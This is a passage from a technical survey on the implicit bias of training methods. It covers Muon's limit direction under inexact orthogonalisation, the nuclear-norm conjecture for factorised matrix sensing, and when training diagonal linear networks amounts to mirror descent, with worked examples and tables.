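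To get from this to a result about the limit, each Muon step can be written as a gradient descent step plus an error. The squared gradient norms have a finite sum over training, so the errors also have a finite sum. At the step sizes in the proof, a gradient descent step never moves two parameter settings further apart, so Muon stays within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run. The parameters in both runs grow like ln t, so a bounded distance between them doesn't change the limit direction. For the logistic loss, the theorem also holds with momentum, including the Nesterov form.

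The theorem requires small step sizes. With the default ε and a single training matrix A = diag(2, 1), η must be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to meet its condition for the logistic loss without momentum. The bound is so small because Muon's late steps are gradient descent steps with a step size of 4.85 × 10⁹·η, and the proof requires these to be stable from the start. For the exponential loss, the bound is about 0.0005. Wu and colleagues used the exponential loss with a step size of 0.05 in their experiments on this example, and training still approached the Frobenius solution, so the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

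### The example A = diag(2, 1)

If A is the only training example and has a positive label, the score is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. The Frobenius solution is diag(0.4, 0.2), whose diagonal entries have ratio 2, and the spectral solution is diag(1/3, 1/3), with ratio 1.

With ε = 0, training that starts from zero reaches neither of them. Every gradient is a negative multiple of A, and the scaling step removes its size, so every update is the same matrix apart from the step size. The ratio of its two entries depends only on the polynomial and the number of iterations:

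| Iterations | Cubic | Quintic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.571 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 1.224 | 1.190 |
| 3 | 1.050 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 1.003 | 1.457 |
| 5 | 1.00002 | 0.618 |

The cubic approaches the spectral solution and nearly reaches it in five iterations. With the quintic, the ratio keeps alternating between values above and below 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the ratio lies between 5/9 and 3/4 at the default of five iterations, so the larger entry of A leads to the smaller entry of W. The resulting classifier has a spectral-norm margin of 2.24, compared with 2.5 for the Frobenius solution and a maximum of 3.

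Removing the stabiliser is therefore not enough to recover the behaviour of ideal Muon. Wu and colleagues separate the effects of the different choices:

| Iterations per step | Stabiliser | Polynomial | Limit direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polar factor | none | none | Largest spectral margin |
| Fixed | fixed, positive | cubic or quintic | Largest Frobenius margin |
| Fixed | zero | cubic or quintic | Can be neither |
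| Tending to infinity | zero | cubic | Largest spectral margin |
| Tending to infinity | zero | quintic | May not exist |
| Tending to infinity | fixed, positive | cubic | Largest spectral margin |
| Growing during training | fixed, positive | cubic | Largest spectral margin |
| Growing during training | random, scaled to the gradient | quintic | Largest spectral margin |

In the three rows marked "tending to infinity", the number of iterations grows first, with the length of training fixed, and the length of training grows afterwards. The order matters because, with a fixed positive ε and any fixed number of cubic iterations, the gradient eventually becomes too small for the iterations to raise its singular values to 1, and the Frobenius result applies.

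### How small the gradients must become

The default ε is 10⁻⁷, but the update is still far from linear when the gradient reaches that size. The five iterations can multiply a singular value by up to 485, so they bring it close to 1 unless it starts below about 1/485 ≈ 0.002. The gradient must therefore fall to about ε/485, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, before the linear approximation starts to hold. For gradients proportional to diag(2, 1), the quintic with five iterations gives these updates:

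| Frobenius norm of the gradient | Ratio of the update's two entries |
|---|---|
| Far above 10⁻⁷ | 0.62 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.98 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.58 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.96 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 2.00 |

If the largest Frobenius margin is 1, the gradient norm under the exponential loss is at least as large as the loss, so the loss must fall below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before Muon starts to act like gradient descent. Even then, the direction of W changes slowly, because W then grows only logarithmically and the earlier updates still make up most of it.

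If training stops at an ordinary loss, such as 0.01, we can therefore infer little about the classifier from the Frobenius theorem. The result for an exact polar factor is also only a rough guide, because the quintic leaves singular values that differ by a factor of up to 2.5 and does not fully raise the smallest ones. These errors can matter when they favour the same singular vectors at every step, as in the example above. They may partly average out when the gradient's singular values vary during training, but none of these theorems proves that.

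### Recovering the spectral margin

More iterations can compensate for the shrinking gradient. For the cubic polynomial, Wu and colleagues show that the update loses at most a fraction

r(1 + ε/‖G‖_F)(2/3)^K

of the best possible alignment with the gradient, where r is the smaller dimension of the matrix. With step sizes proportional to 1/(t + 1), the gradient shrinks no faster than 1/t, so a number of iterations proportional to ln t is enough to keep this loss under control. They use

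Kₜ = ⌈2 ln(t + 2)/ln 1.5⌉,

which is 4 at the start, 35 after 1,000 steps and 69 after a million. Under the exponential loss and without momentum, training then reaches the largest spectral-norm margin for any fixed ε, with an error that shrinks like 1/ln t. The shrinking step sizes are important here. With a constant step size, the gradient could fall exponentially, and the same argument would require the number of iterations to grow in proportion to t.

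Wu and colleagues compared these variants on five synthetic data sets, each containing twelve 4 × 4 matrices, using the cubic polynomial and ε = 0.1. Muon favoured the Frobenius margin with three iterations per step, but closely followed the version with an exact polar factor when the number of iterations grew.

The quintic needs a different remedy because extra iterations do not bring its singular values closer to 1. Wu and colleagues draw a new random ε at every step, scaled to the size of the current gradient. The singular values then enter the iterations at a different scale each time, and the quintic's errors average out over training. They prove that this method reaches the largest spectral-norm margin with probability one, but no standard implementation chooses ε this way. It is an open question whether the quintic can recover the spectral margin with a fixed positive ε.

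## Gradient descent on two matrix factors and the nuclear-norm conjecture

So far we have varied the optimiser, usually with models that are linear in their parameters. We now keep gradient descent and change the parameters. To learn a matrix X, we write it as X = UUᵀ and train U. This does not change which matrices fit the data exactly, but gradient descent from a small initialisation tends towards matrices of low rank and small nuclear norm. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that under the squared error it leads to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurements that commute, but Zhao notes that the conjecture is false in general, as a later section explains.

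### How training U moves X

In matrix sensing, the data are m symmetric n × n matrices A₁, …, Aₘ and m numbers y₁, …, yₘ. The task is to find a matrix X with ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = yᵢ for every i, where ⟨A, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and X. In matrix completion, each Aᵢ picks out one entry of X.

Gunasekar and colleagues require X to be positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Every such matrix equals UUᵀ for some n × n matrix U, so a full-size U excludes no positive semidefinite solution. A U with fewer columns would cap the rank of X, and the low rank would come from the model rather than the optimiser. Rectangular problems with X = UVᵀ also fit this framework, because X can be treated as an off-diagonal block of a larger positive semidefinite matrix.

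Let rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ be the error on measurement i. Half the squared error then has the gradient G = Σᵢ rᵢAᵢ with respect to X and, by the chain rule, 2GU with respect to U. Dropping the factor 2, which changes only the speed, gradient flow on U is dU/dt = −GU. The product rule gives the resulting motion of X:

dX/dt = (dU/dt)Uᵀ + U(dU/dt)ᵀ = −GX − XG.

Gradient flow on X itself is dX/dt = −G. Starting from zero, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm. The factorised flow multiplies G by X, so X changes quickly in directions where it is large and slowly in directions where it is small.

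Training U cannot start at zero because the gradient 2GU vanishes there. The flow also never changes the rank of X in finite time, so it needs a full-rank start to be able to reach every solution. From such a start, X can approach a low-rank matrix only in the limit, as some of its eigenvalues become far smaller than the others.

The nuclear norm may matter here because it measures the size of U. For a positive semidefinite matrix, the nuclear norm equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and the trace of UUᵀ is the squared Frobenius norm of U. Among the matrices X = UUᵀ that fit the data, the one with the smallest nuclear norm therefore comes from the U with the smallest Frobenius norm. In a linear model, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest parameters that fit the data, but the span argument behind that result does not apply here because the predictions are quadratic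 in U.

### One measurement

Suppose the only measurement matrix is A = diag(2, 1), with target 1. An exact fit must satisfy 2X₁₁ + X₂₂ = 1. Gradient descent on X from zero moves along A and ends at diag(0.4, 0.2).

The factorised flow has an explicit solution in this case. If s is minus the integral of the error r over time, then

X = exp(sA) X₀ exp(sA),

where exp is the matrix exponential, which for a diagonal matrix exponentiates each diagonal entry. From the start X₀ = αI, this gives X₁₁ = αe^(4s) and X₂₂ = αe^(2s), so X₂₂² = αX₁₁ throughout training. Combining this with the condition for an exact fit determines the end point:

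| Method and start | End point | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Descent on X from zero | diag(0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Factorised flow, α = 1 | diag(0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Factorised flow, α = 0.01 | diag(0.466, 0.068) | 0.534 |
| Factorised flow, α = 0.0001 | diag(0.496, 0.007) | 0.504 |
| Factorised flow, α → 0 | diag(0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The last row is the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The largest eigenvalue of A is 2, so ⟨A, X⟩ is at most twice the trace of X, and an exact fit needs a trace of at least 0.5. The row for α = 1 has the same two numbers that exponentiated gradient descent produced on the input (1, 2), because the factorised flow on diagonal matrices is a form of mirror descent, as the next section shows.

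A small initialisation favours the first entry because it grows at twice the rate of the second. A smaller initialisation gives both entries longer to grow before the model fits the target, so they end up further apart. The remaining error, X₂₂, is about √(α/2) for small α, so making α 100 times smaller reduces the error only tenfold.

The step size also affects the solution. A finite step U → U − ηGU changes X by −η(GX + XG) + η²GXG, and the last term moves X off the curve X₂₂² = αX₁₁. With α = 0.0001 and η = 0.25, training ends at about diag(0.495, 0.010), where the second entry is about 50% larger than under gradient flow.

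### The conjecture and its proof for commuting measurements

The factorised flow starts from αX₀, where X₀ is any full-rank matrix, and runs until it converges. The conjecture concerns the limit of the end points as α then shrinks to zero. If this limit exists and fits the data exactly, it is conjectured to have the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that do so. Gunasekar and colleagues considered the exact fit a mild assumption, because earlier work had shown that with a full-size U every local minimum is also a global one, and that gradient descent almost always reaches a local minimum.

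Their Theorem 1 proves the conjecture for starts of the form αI when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. The flow then has the same kind of solution as with one measurement,

X = exp(S) · αI · exp(S), with S = Σᵢ sᵢAᵢ,

where sᵢ is minus the integral of rᵢ over time.

The next step is a test for the smallest nuclear norm. An exact fit X passes it if there are numbers νᵢ such that the matrix N = Σᵢ νᵢAᵢ has no eigenvalue above 1 and satisfies NX = X. To see why this is enough, let Z be any other positive semidefinite exact fit. Then

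trace(Z) ≥ ⟨N, Z⟩ = Σᵢ νᵢyᵢ = ⟨N, X⟩ = trace(X).

The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of N exceeds 1, and the two middle steps hold because Z and X both fit the data.

Symmetric matrices that commute share one set of perpendicular eigenvectors, a fact that *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (2025) also uses in its version of the proof. Let xₖ and σₖ be the eigenvalues of X and S for the k-th shared eigenvector. The explicit solution gives xₖ = αe^(2σₖ). Now choose νᵢ = 2sᵢ/ln(1/α). The k-th eigenvalue of N is then

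2σₖ/ln(1/α) = 1 + ln xₖ/ln(1/α).

As α tends to zero, ln(1/α) grows without bound. If xₖ has a positive limit, the corresponding eigenvalue of N tends to 1. If xₖ tends to zero, its logarithm becomes negative and the eigenvalue falls below 1. So X passes the test in the limit. In the example, N is diag(0.924, 0.462) at α = 0.0001 and tends to diag(1, 0.5) as α shrinks.

The proof depends only on X staying on the surface of matrices exp(S) · αI · exp(S), not on the particular values of the errors rᵢ, so it still holds if each infinitesimal step uses a random subset of the measurements. But this surface is curved, unlike the span in a linear model, so finite steps and momentum move X off it.

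Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, strengthen the theorem. They prove that the flow converges instead of assuming it, and they identify the end point for every α, not only in the limit. Among the positive semidefinite exact fits, the flow from αI reaches the one that minimises

Σₖ [λₖ ln λₖ + (ln(1/α) − 1)λₖ],

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of X. When α is tiny, the factor ln(1/α) is large and the sum of the eigenvalues dominates, which is the nuclear norm. When α is huge, the factor is negative and the flow favours the largest nuclear norm.

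Few practical problems have commuting measurements. In *Compressive Sensing*, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) point out that at most n linearly independent n × n measurement matrices can commute, whereas even a general rank-one matrix has 2n − 1 degrees of freedom. Commuting measurements therefore cannot determine such a matrix uniquely.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Measurements fail to commute even in small matrix completion problems. Suppose we observe the two entries in the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix. The first measurement matrix, A₁, has a single 1 in the top-left corner. The second, A₂, can be taken to have a 1 in each off-diagonal position. Then A₁A₂ has its only 1 at the top right, while A₂A₁ has it at the bottom left.

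For matrices that do not commute, exp(A₁)exp(A₂) differs from exp(A₁ + A₂), and the order of the factors matters. If X starts at the identity matrix and moves one unit along measurement A₁, then one unit along A₂, it ends with rows (19.0, 15.2) and (15.2, 12.6). In the opposite order, the rows are (27.8, 9.9) and (9.9, 3.8). The totals s₁ and s₂ are the same both times, so they no longer determine X.

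The flow instead follows a time-ordered exponential, a product of many small exponentials in the order training applied them. Moving briefly along A₁, then A₂, then back along each can push X in directions that no weighted sum of the measurements allows. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that even with two measurements, a suitable sequence of errors could generally steer X towards any positive semidefinite matrix. A proof therefore has to rely on how the errors behave during training.

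They expected the errors to change smoothly, because moving far in one of these extra directions would take a huge number of tiny loops. In that case, the effect of the ordering should become negligible as the initialisation shrinks. Their numerical tests agreed with this, but they had no proof.

### Experiments on the conjecture

In their first experiments, Gunasekar and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 × 50 positive semidefinite matrices from random measurements. When the true matrix had rank 2, they used 300 measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent on a full-size U, with small steps from a start close to zero, reconstructed the matrix well, and the solution's nuclear norm was almost the smallest possible among matrices that fit the measurements. Gradient descent on X, with a projection that kept X positive semidefinite,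 fitted the measurements but reconstructed the matrix poorly.

Factorisation alone did not ensure a low reconstruction error. When U had fewer than 50 columns and gradient descent started from a U built from the poor solution that descent on X had found, training ended at another exact fit with a large reconstruction error. Starting from a larger random U or taking larger steps also changed the result.

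A further experiment used only 25 measurements, too few for any method to recover a rank-2 matrix. Factorised descent still tended to reach exact fits with a low nuclear norm. The conjecture concerns which exact fit training reaches, not whether that fit is the true matrix, so it applies even when the data are insufficient to find the true matrix.

Gunasekar and colleagues then searched small problems exhaustively. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six free entries, so there are 15 ways to choose four to observe. They filled each pattern with every combination of ten values between −1 and 1, which gave 150,000 problems, and discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion. Most runs from random starts of norm 0.001 or 0.00001 ended at a matrix whose nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible, and numerical error could account for the largest deviation. Runs from starts of norm 1 matched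 the minimum less closely.

This was strong evidence for matrices of that size but could not rule out counterexamples among larger ones. In some of the larger experiments, the nuclear norm reached was visibly above the minimum possible. Gunasekar and colleagues offered three explanations: the starting point was not infinitely small, the numerical solution of the flow was inexact, or the conjecture needed weakening.

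The last experiment used real data, the MovieLens 100k set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The model was X = UVᵀ with no limit on the rank, and the test set contained ten ratings per user.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on X | 20,912 | 1.000 |

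The nuclear norm of the factorised solution was about 6% above the minimum, while that of the solution from descent on X was about 150% above it. Yet the factorised solution predicted the held-out ratings better than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This was one run with a coarse approximation of the flow, so the difference could have several causes. But it shows that a lower nuclear norm need not mean better predictions, even among solutions that fit the training ratings almost perfectly.

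### Recovery under restricted isometry

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved the first result for measurements that do not commute. They replaced commutation with the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Formally, the measurements have this property for rank r and a constant δ if every matrix X of rank at most r satisfies

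(1 − δ)‖X‖²_F ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²_F.

The lower bound prevents two different low-rank matrices from having the same measurements. If two different matrices of rank r fitted the same data, their difference would have rank at most 2r and all its measurements would be zero. The property for rank 2r rules this out when δ is below 1.

Measurement matrices with random Gaussian entries have the property with high probability once there are enough of them. The measurements in matrix completion do not have it, because a rank-one matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved gives zero on every measurement.

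Suppose the true matrix X* has rank r and spectral norm 1, and let κ be the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. Li and colleagues assume the restricted isometry property for rank 4r, with δ at most a small constant divided by κ³√r·log²n. Gradient descent starts at α times an orthogonal matrix, with α at most of order 1/n, and uses a fixed step size η of at most order δ. Up to constant factors, their theorem then guarantees

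‖UUᵀ − X*‖²_F ≤ α√n/κ²

at every step between κ·ln(n/α)/η and 1/(η√(nκα)). Unlike the conjecture, the theorem covers finite steps and a finite start.

The guarantee holds only for a limited range of steps, but a small initialisation makes that range long. For n = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, the range is from about 28/η to 10,000/η steps, ignoring constants. In a simulation with an initialisation of size 0.01, the test error was still falling after 100,000 steps.

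The proof first considers unlimited Gaussian measurements. In that case, a step of gradient descent is

U → U − η(UUᵀ − X*)U.

The term ηX*U makes U grow exponentially in the directions of X*. In all other directions, only the term −ηUUᵀU acts, and it shrinks U. If U starts small, it therefore stays small except in the directions of X*.

With limited data, the gradient contains errors, but restricted isometry keeps them small as long as UUᵀ is close to a low-rank matrix. The unwanted part of U then grows much more slowly than the part that matches X*, so UUᵀ gets close to X* before the unwanted part becomes noticeable. The factorisation is essential because the errors are multiplied by U, so they are tiny in directions where U is tiny, whereas gradient descent on X adds them directly to X.

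Simulations by Li and colleagues support both parts of this explanation. With an initialisation of size 1, the relative training error fell below 0.0001 while the relative test error stayed around 0.1. Smaller initialisations narrowed this gap. For a rank-one target, projected gradient descent on X did much worse than factorised gradient descent, and its results worsened when n rose from 100 to 150.

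They also applied the method to a neural network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. The network's output for an input x is ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩, so each training example acts as a measurement matrix xxᵀ. These matrices do not satisfy restricted isometry, so the theorem for this network covers a modified algorithm that ignores examples with very large outputs and rescales U after each step.

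The theorem confirms the conjecture's prediction in its setting, because under restricted isometry X* has the smallest nuclear norm of all exact fits. But X* also has the lowest rank, so the theorem doesn't settle whether gradient descent is biased towards low nuclear norm or low rank. Wu and Rebeschini separated the two properties in simulations with 50 × 50 matrices of rank 5. With 750 measurements, the true matrix was the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and factorised descent closely followed a mirror descent method designed to find that solution. With 250 measurements, the true matrix no longer had the smallest nuclear norm. From starts below 0.001, factorised descent reached solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, which is lower when fewer singular values make up most of the total.

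The assumptions may also be stronger than necessary. For Gaussian measurements, the condition on δ requires the number of measurements to be proportional to κ⁶r²n, up to logarithms, whereas minimising the nuclear norm directly needs only about rn. Li and colleagues conjectured that a small constant δ would suffice. According to Chou and colleagues, later proofs extended the result to two separate factors with random Gaussian starts, but it is still unclear whether the number of measurements must depend on κ and r². They also describe the extension to three or more factors as an open problem.

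### Exponential-type losses

For classification, the start and the step size matter less. Theorem 7 in the 2018 paper by Gunasekar and colleagues covers gradient descent on U under the exponential loss, where the score of example n is ⟨UUᵀ, Xₙ⟩ and some positive semidefinite matrix classifies every example correctly. The start can be any full-rank matrix and the step sizes any finite sequence. The theorem makes three assumptions about training:

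- The loss tends to zero.
- The direction of U converges.
- The direction of the gradient with respect to UUᵀ converges.

For almost all such data sets, the limit direction of U is then proportional to a first-order stationary point of the problem of minimising ‖U‖²_F subject to every example being classified correctly with a score of absolute value at least 1. Since ‖U‖²_F is the nuclear norm of UUᵀ, a global minimum gives the largest margin in the nuclear norm among positive semidefinite classifiers.

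The proof follows the late steps of training. Let Z be the negative gradient with respect to UUᵀ. Up to a constant, each step adds ηZU to U. Once the directions of Z and U have settled, every step points in nearly the same direction as ZU. Because U grows without bound, these late steps outweigh the starting point and the early steps, so U must point along ZU. The support vectors alone determine the limiting direction of Z, as they do in linear models. This and the alignment of U with ZU are the conditions for a stationary point.

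The example A = diag(2, 1), now with a positive label, shows why the starting point stops mattering under the exponential loss. The flow from αI still satisfies X₂₂² = αX₁₁, so the ratio X₂₂/X₁₁ equals √(α/X₁₁). With the squared error and small α, X₁₁ stops near 0.5, so the ratio settles at about √(2α). The exponential loss instead makes X₁₁ grow without bound, so the ratio tends to zero for every α.

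But it does so extremely slowly. Starting from α = 1, the ratio reaches 0.1 only when X₁₁ is 100 and the loss is below 10⁻⁹⁰. When the loss is 0.01, the ratio is still 0.78 starting from α = 1, compared with 0.007 starting from α = 0.0001. A small α is therefore still needed to produce a nearly low-rank classifier in a training run of realistic length.

A first-order stationary point is also not always the best solution. In the example, diag(0, 1) is a stationary point with nuclear norm 1, twice that of the best solution, diag(0.5, 0). The flow from αI avoids diag(0, 1) because the first entry starts above zero and grows faster than the second. Gunasekar and colleagues expected training to reach the largest margin in general, since every second-order stationary point of the problem is a global minimum, but they left the proof to future work.

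Theorem 7 also makes substantial assumptions about training. It requires the loss to converge to zero and the directions of both U and the gradient to converge. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that the loss converges for a class of factorisation problems that includes cross-entropy, from any initialisation and with a uniform bound on the step size, but this is weaker than what Theorem 7 requires.

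## When training the factors amounts to mirror descent

Gradient flow on the factors of a model moves their product differently from gradient flow on the product itself, because changing the parameterisation changes the geometry. For some parameterisations the product follows a mirror flow, and the theorem on mirror descent then identifies which of the solutions that fit the data exactly training reaches. This holds for diagonal linear networks, in which each weight of a linear model is computed from its own small set of trained parameters, but not for matrix factorisation in general.

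### How new parameters change the geometry

Suppose a linear model has weights w, but training adjusts other parameters θ, with w = G(θ). Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives ∂wᵢ/∂θⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is Jᵀ∇L(w), so gradient flow on θ moves w according to

dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w).

Here JJᵀ acts as the inverse metric in natural gradient descent, so w follows a mirror flow if JJᵀ is always the inverse Hessian of one fixed potential.

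The simplest case is wᵢ = uᵢ². Here JJᵀ is diagonal with entries 4wᵢ, so the potential's Hessian must have entries 1/(4wᵢ), and a quarter of the entropy potential has exactly this Hessian. If every weight starts at α, training therefore ends at the exact fit that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ + (ln(1/α) − 1) Σᵢ wᵢ.

This is Wu and Rebeschini's formula with weights in place of eigenvalues, and the second sum again dominates as α shrinks to zero. The weights are squares and so cannot be negative, which makes that sum their ℓ1 norm. The limit is therefore the non-negative exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues obtained this result in 2017 as Corollary 2 of their theorem on commuting measurements, which applies here because diagonal matrices always commute.

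### Weights of either sign

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², which allows negative weights. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α, so the weights start at zero. This model is equivalent to a two-layer network with wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of the two layers.

Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. Gradient flow gives duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ, so the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α² throughout training. With sᵢ equal to −4 times the integral of gᵢ over time, the solution is

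wᵢ = α²(e^(sᵢ) − e^(−sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(sᵢ).

The vector s lies in the span of the data, so it acts as the vector of dual variables. Solving for sᵢ gives arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²), and integrating this gives the potential:

Q_α(w) = Σᵢ [wᵢ arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) − √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

Q_α is a version of the hyperbolic entropy with a scale set by α. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the flow converges to an exact fit, that fit has the smallest Q_α of all exact fits. A weight much smaller in magnitude than α² adds about wᵢ²/(4α²) to Q_α, as in a squared ℓ2 norm. A much larger weight adds about |wᵢ|(ln(|wᵢ|/α²) − 1), which is nearly proportional to |wᵢ| when α is tiny.

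For the input (1, 2) with target 1, the end point moves from the smallest ℓ2 solution to the smallest ℓ1 solution as α falls:

| Starting scale α | End point | ℓ1 norm | Final u₂ divided by its start | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α → ∞ | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.600 | 1.10 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | (0.158, 0.421) | 0.579 | 2.21 | 0.895 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.533 | 6.83 | 0.667 |
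| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.504 | 70.5 | 0.518 |
| α → 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | unbounded | 0.5 |

Most of the change happens between α = 1 and α = 0.01. Large α gives the kernel (or lazy) regime, named after kernel methods, which fit a linear model to fixed features. In this regime the factors hardly change in relative terms, so JJᵀ stays close to 8α² times the identity matrix and w moves as it would under plain gradient flow. Small α gives the rich regime, in which the factors change by large multiples and the geometry changes with them.

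The factors can start at different sizes. If uᵢ and vᵢ start at αcᵢ, a large α leads to the exact fit with the smallest Σᵢ wᵢ²/cᵢ², whereas a tiny α leads to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, whatever the cᵢ are. The second result requires all the starting values to shrink in proportion. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) points out that if they shrink at different rates, training minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm in which each |wᵢ| is multiplied by ln(1/αᵢ). In the example, starting values of 0.01 for the first weight and 10⁻⁸ for the second make the penalty on the second four times as large, and training ends almost exactly at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0.5).

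*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that, in the two-layer form, making one layer's starting weights much larger than the other's also pushes the model towards the kernel regime, even when their product is small.

### How small the start must be

Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially large α is enough to bring the solution's ℓ2 norm close to the minimum, but their guarantee for the ℓ1 norm requires an exponentially small α. The potential Q_α differs from a multiple of the ℓ1 norm by a relative amount of about 1/ln(1/α), so halving the difference requires squaring α.

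How small α must be depends on the data. For the input (1, 2), w₁ ends at about 0.7α, so a moderately small α is enough. For the input (1, 1.01), the smallest ℓ1 solution also puts all the weight on the second feature, but α has to be below 10⁻⁵⁰ before w₁ falls to a tenth of w₂. The ℓ1 norm is within 1% of its minimum at much larger α, because putting weight on the first feature barely increases it.

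*Kernel and Rich Regimes* also tests whether training reaches the exact fit whose factors are closest to their starting values. It does in the limits of small and large α, but not in between. At α = 0.1, the closest factors in the example give the weights (0.026, 0.487), while gradient flow ends at (0.067, 0.467).

A small start helps when the true weights are sparse. With r nonzero weights out of d and random Gaussian inputs, the smallest ℓ1 solution predicts well from a number of examples proportional to r ln d, whereas the smallest ℓ2 solution needs a number proportional to d. For noiseless data in general, Chou and colleagues give the exact condition under which minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers every vector with at most r nonzero entries. Every nonzero vector that is perpendicular to all the inputs must have less than half its ℓ1 norm in any r of its entries. However, a small start slows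 training, because the loss has a saddle point where all the factors are zero.

With more factors, so that wᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D with D of 3 or more, the two limits are still the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions, but α only has to be polynomially small to approach the ℓ1 solution. If the powers uᵢ^D and vᵢ^D start at 0.0001 in the example, w₁ ends at 0.0070 with D = 2 and at 0.0006 with D = 3. By contrast, an explicit penalty on the squared size of the factors amounts to penalising the sum of |wᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparse weights more strongly as D grows.

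*Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) proves tight upper and lower bounds for the implicit ℓ1 regularisation of diagonal networks. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) covers deep diagonal networks and general two-layer ones, and shows that training from infinitely small initial weights leads to the minimum of a modified ℓ1 norm.

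Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, shows that the training trajectory from a small initialisation closely follows the lasso path, with longer training corresponding to a weaker penalty. The match is exact if the lasso path is monotone and approximate otherwise. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as an ℓ1 penalty.

### Which parameterisations give a mirror flow

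Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a general condition. They call a parameterisation w = G(θ) commuting if, for every pair of weights wᵢ and wⱼ,

∇²Gⱼ(θ)∇Gᵢ(θ) = ∇²Gᵢ(θ)∇Gⱼ(θ).

If moving θ along the gradients of wᵢ and wⱼ leads to the same place in either order, the position of θ depends only on the starting point and on the total movement along each gradient. These totals serve as the dual variables. If the gradients of the weights are also linearly independent everywhere, and a technical condition on the flows holds, w follows a mirror flow. Its potential depends on the parameterisation and the starting point but not on the loss.

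Diagonal networks meet the condition because each weight has its own factors, so changing one weight does not affect the gradient of another. If each weight is a quadratic function ½θᵀAᵢθ, the condition requires the matrices Aᵢ to commute. For underdetermined regression with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², Li and colleagues also prove that the flow converges, which earlier work had assumed.

Matrix factorisation with X = UUᵀ fails the commutativity condition whenever the loss can depend on both a diagonal and an off-diagonal entry of X. If the measurements involve only diagonal entries, the relevant part of the parameterisation commutes, which is consistent with the 2017 proof for commuting measurements.

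We can also see the failure in the metric. With a square, full-rank U, the flow dX/dt = −GX − XG depends on X alone, so it has a well-defined metric on the space of matrices X. A metric has a potential only if its derivatives satisfy the symmetry condition that Gunasekar and colleagues give in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*. At X = diag(a, b), one case of this condition requires a derivative with respect to the off-diagonal entry to equal a derivative with respect to the first diagonal entry. Their ratio is (a + b)/2a, so they are equal only when a = b. The metric I + wwᵀ, which fails the same test, measures distances along a bowl-shaped surface whose height above w is ½‖w‖².

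This rules out proving the nuclear-norm conjecture with a single potential that works for every loss. It does not refute the conjecture, because the end points for particular data could still minimise the nuclear norm.

Conversely, Li and colleagues prove that every mirror flow with a smooth potential comes from gradient flow under some commuting parameterisation. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, which guarantees that a suitable parameterisation exists but gives no practical way to construct it. Their necessary condition for a mirror flow is slightly weaker than commutation, and they conjecture that it is also sufficient.

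When the measurements do commute, the width of a factorisation affects whether training is in the rich or the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues consider X = UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns and random starting entries of typical size α. The entries of X start at about α²√k, but the regime depends on the diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ, which start at about α²k. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.02, the entries of X start at about 0.04 and those diagonal entries at about 4. A wide model can therefore be in the kernel regime even though its initial predictions are close to zero. The theorem covers very large k, and experiments on matrix completion, where the measurements do not commute, showed a similar pattern.

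### Finite steps

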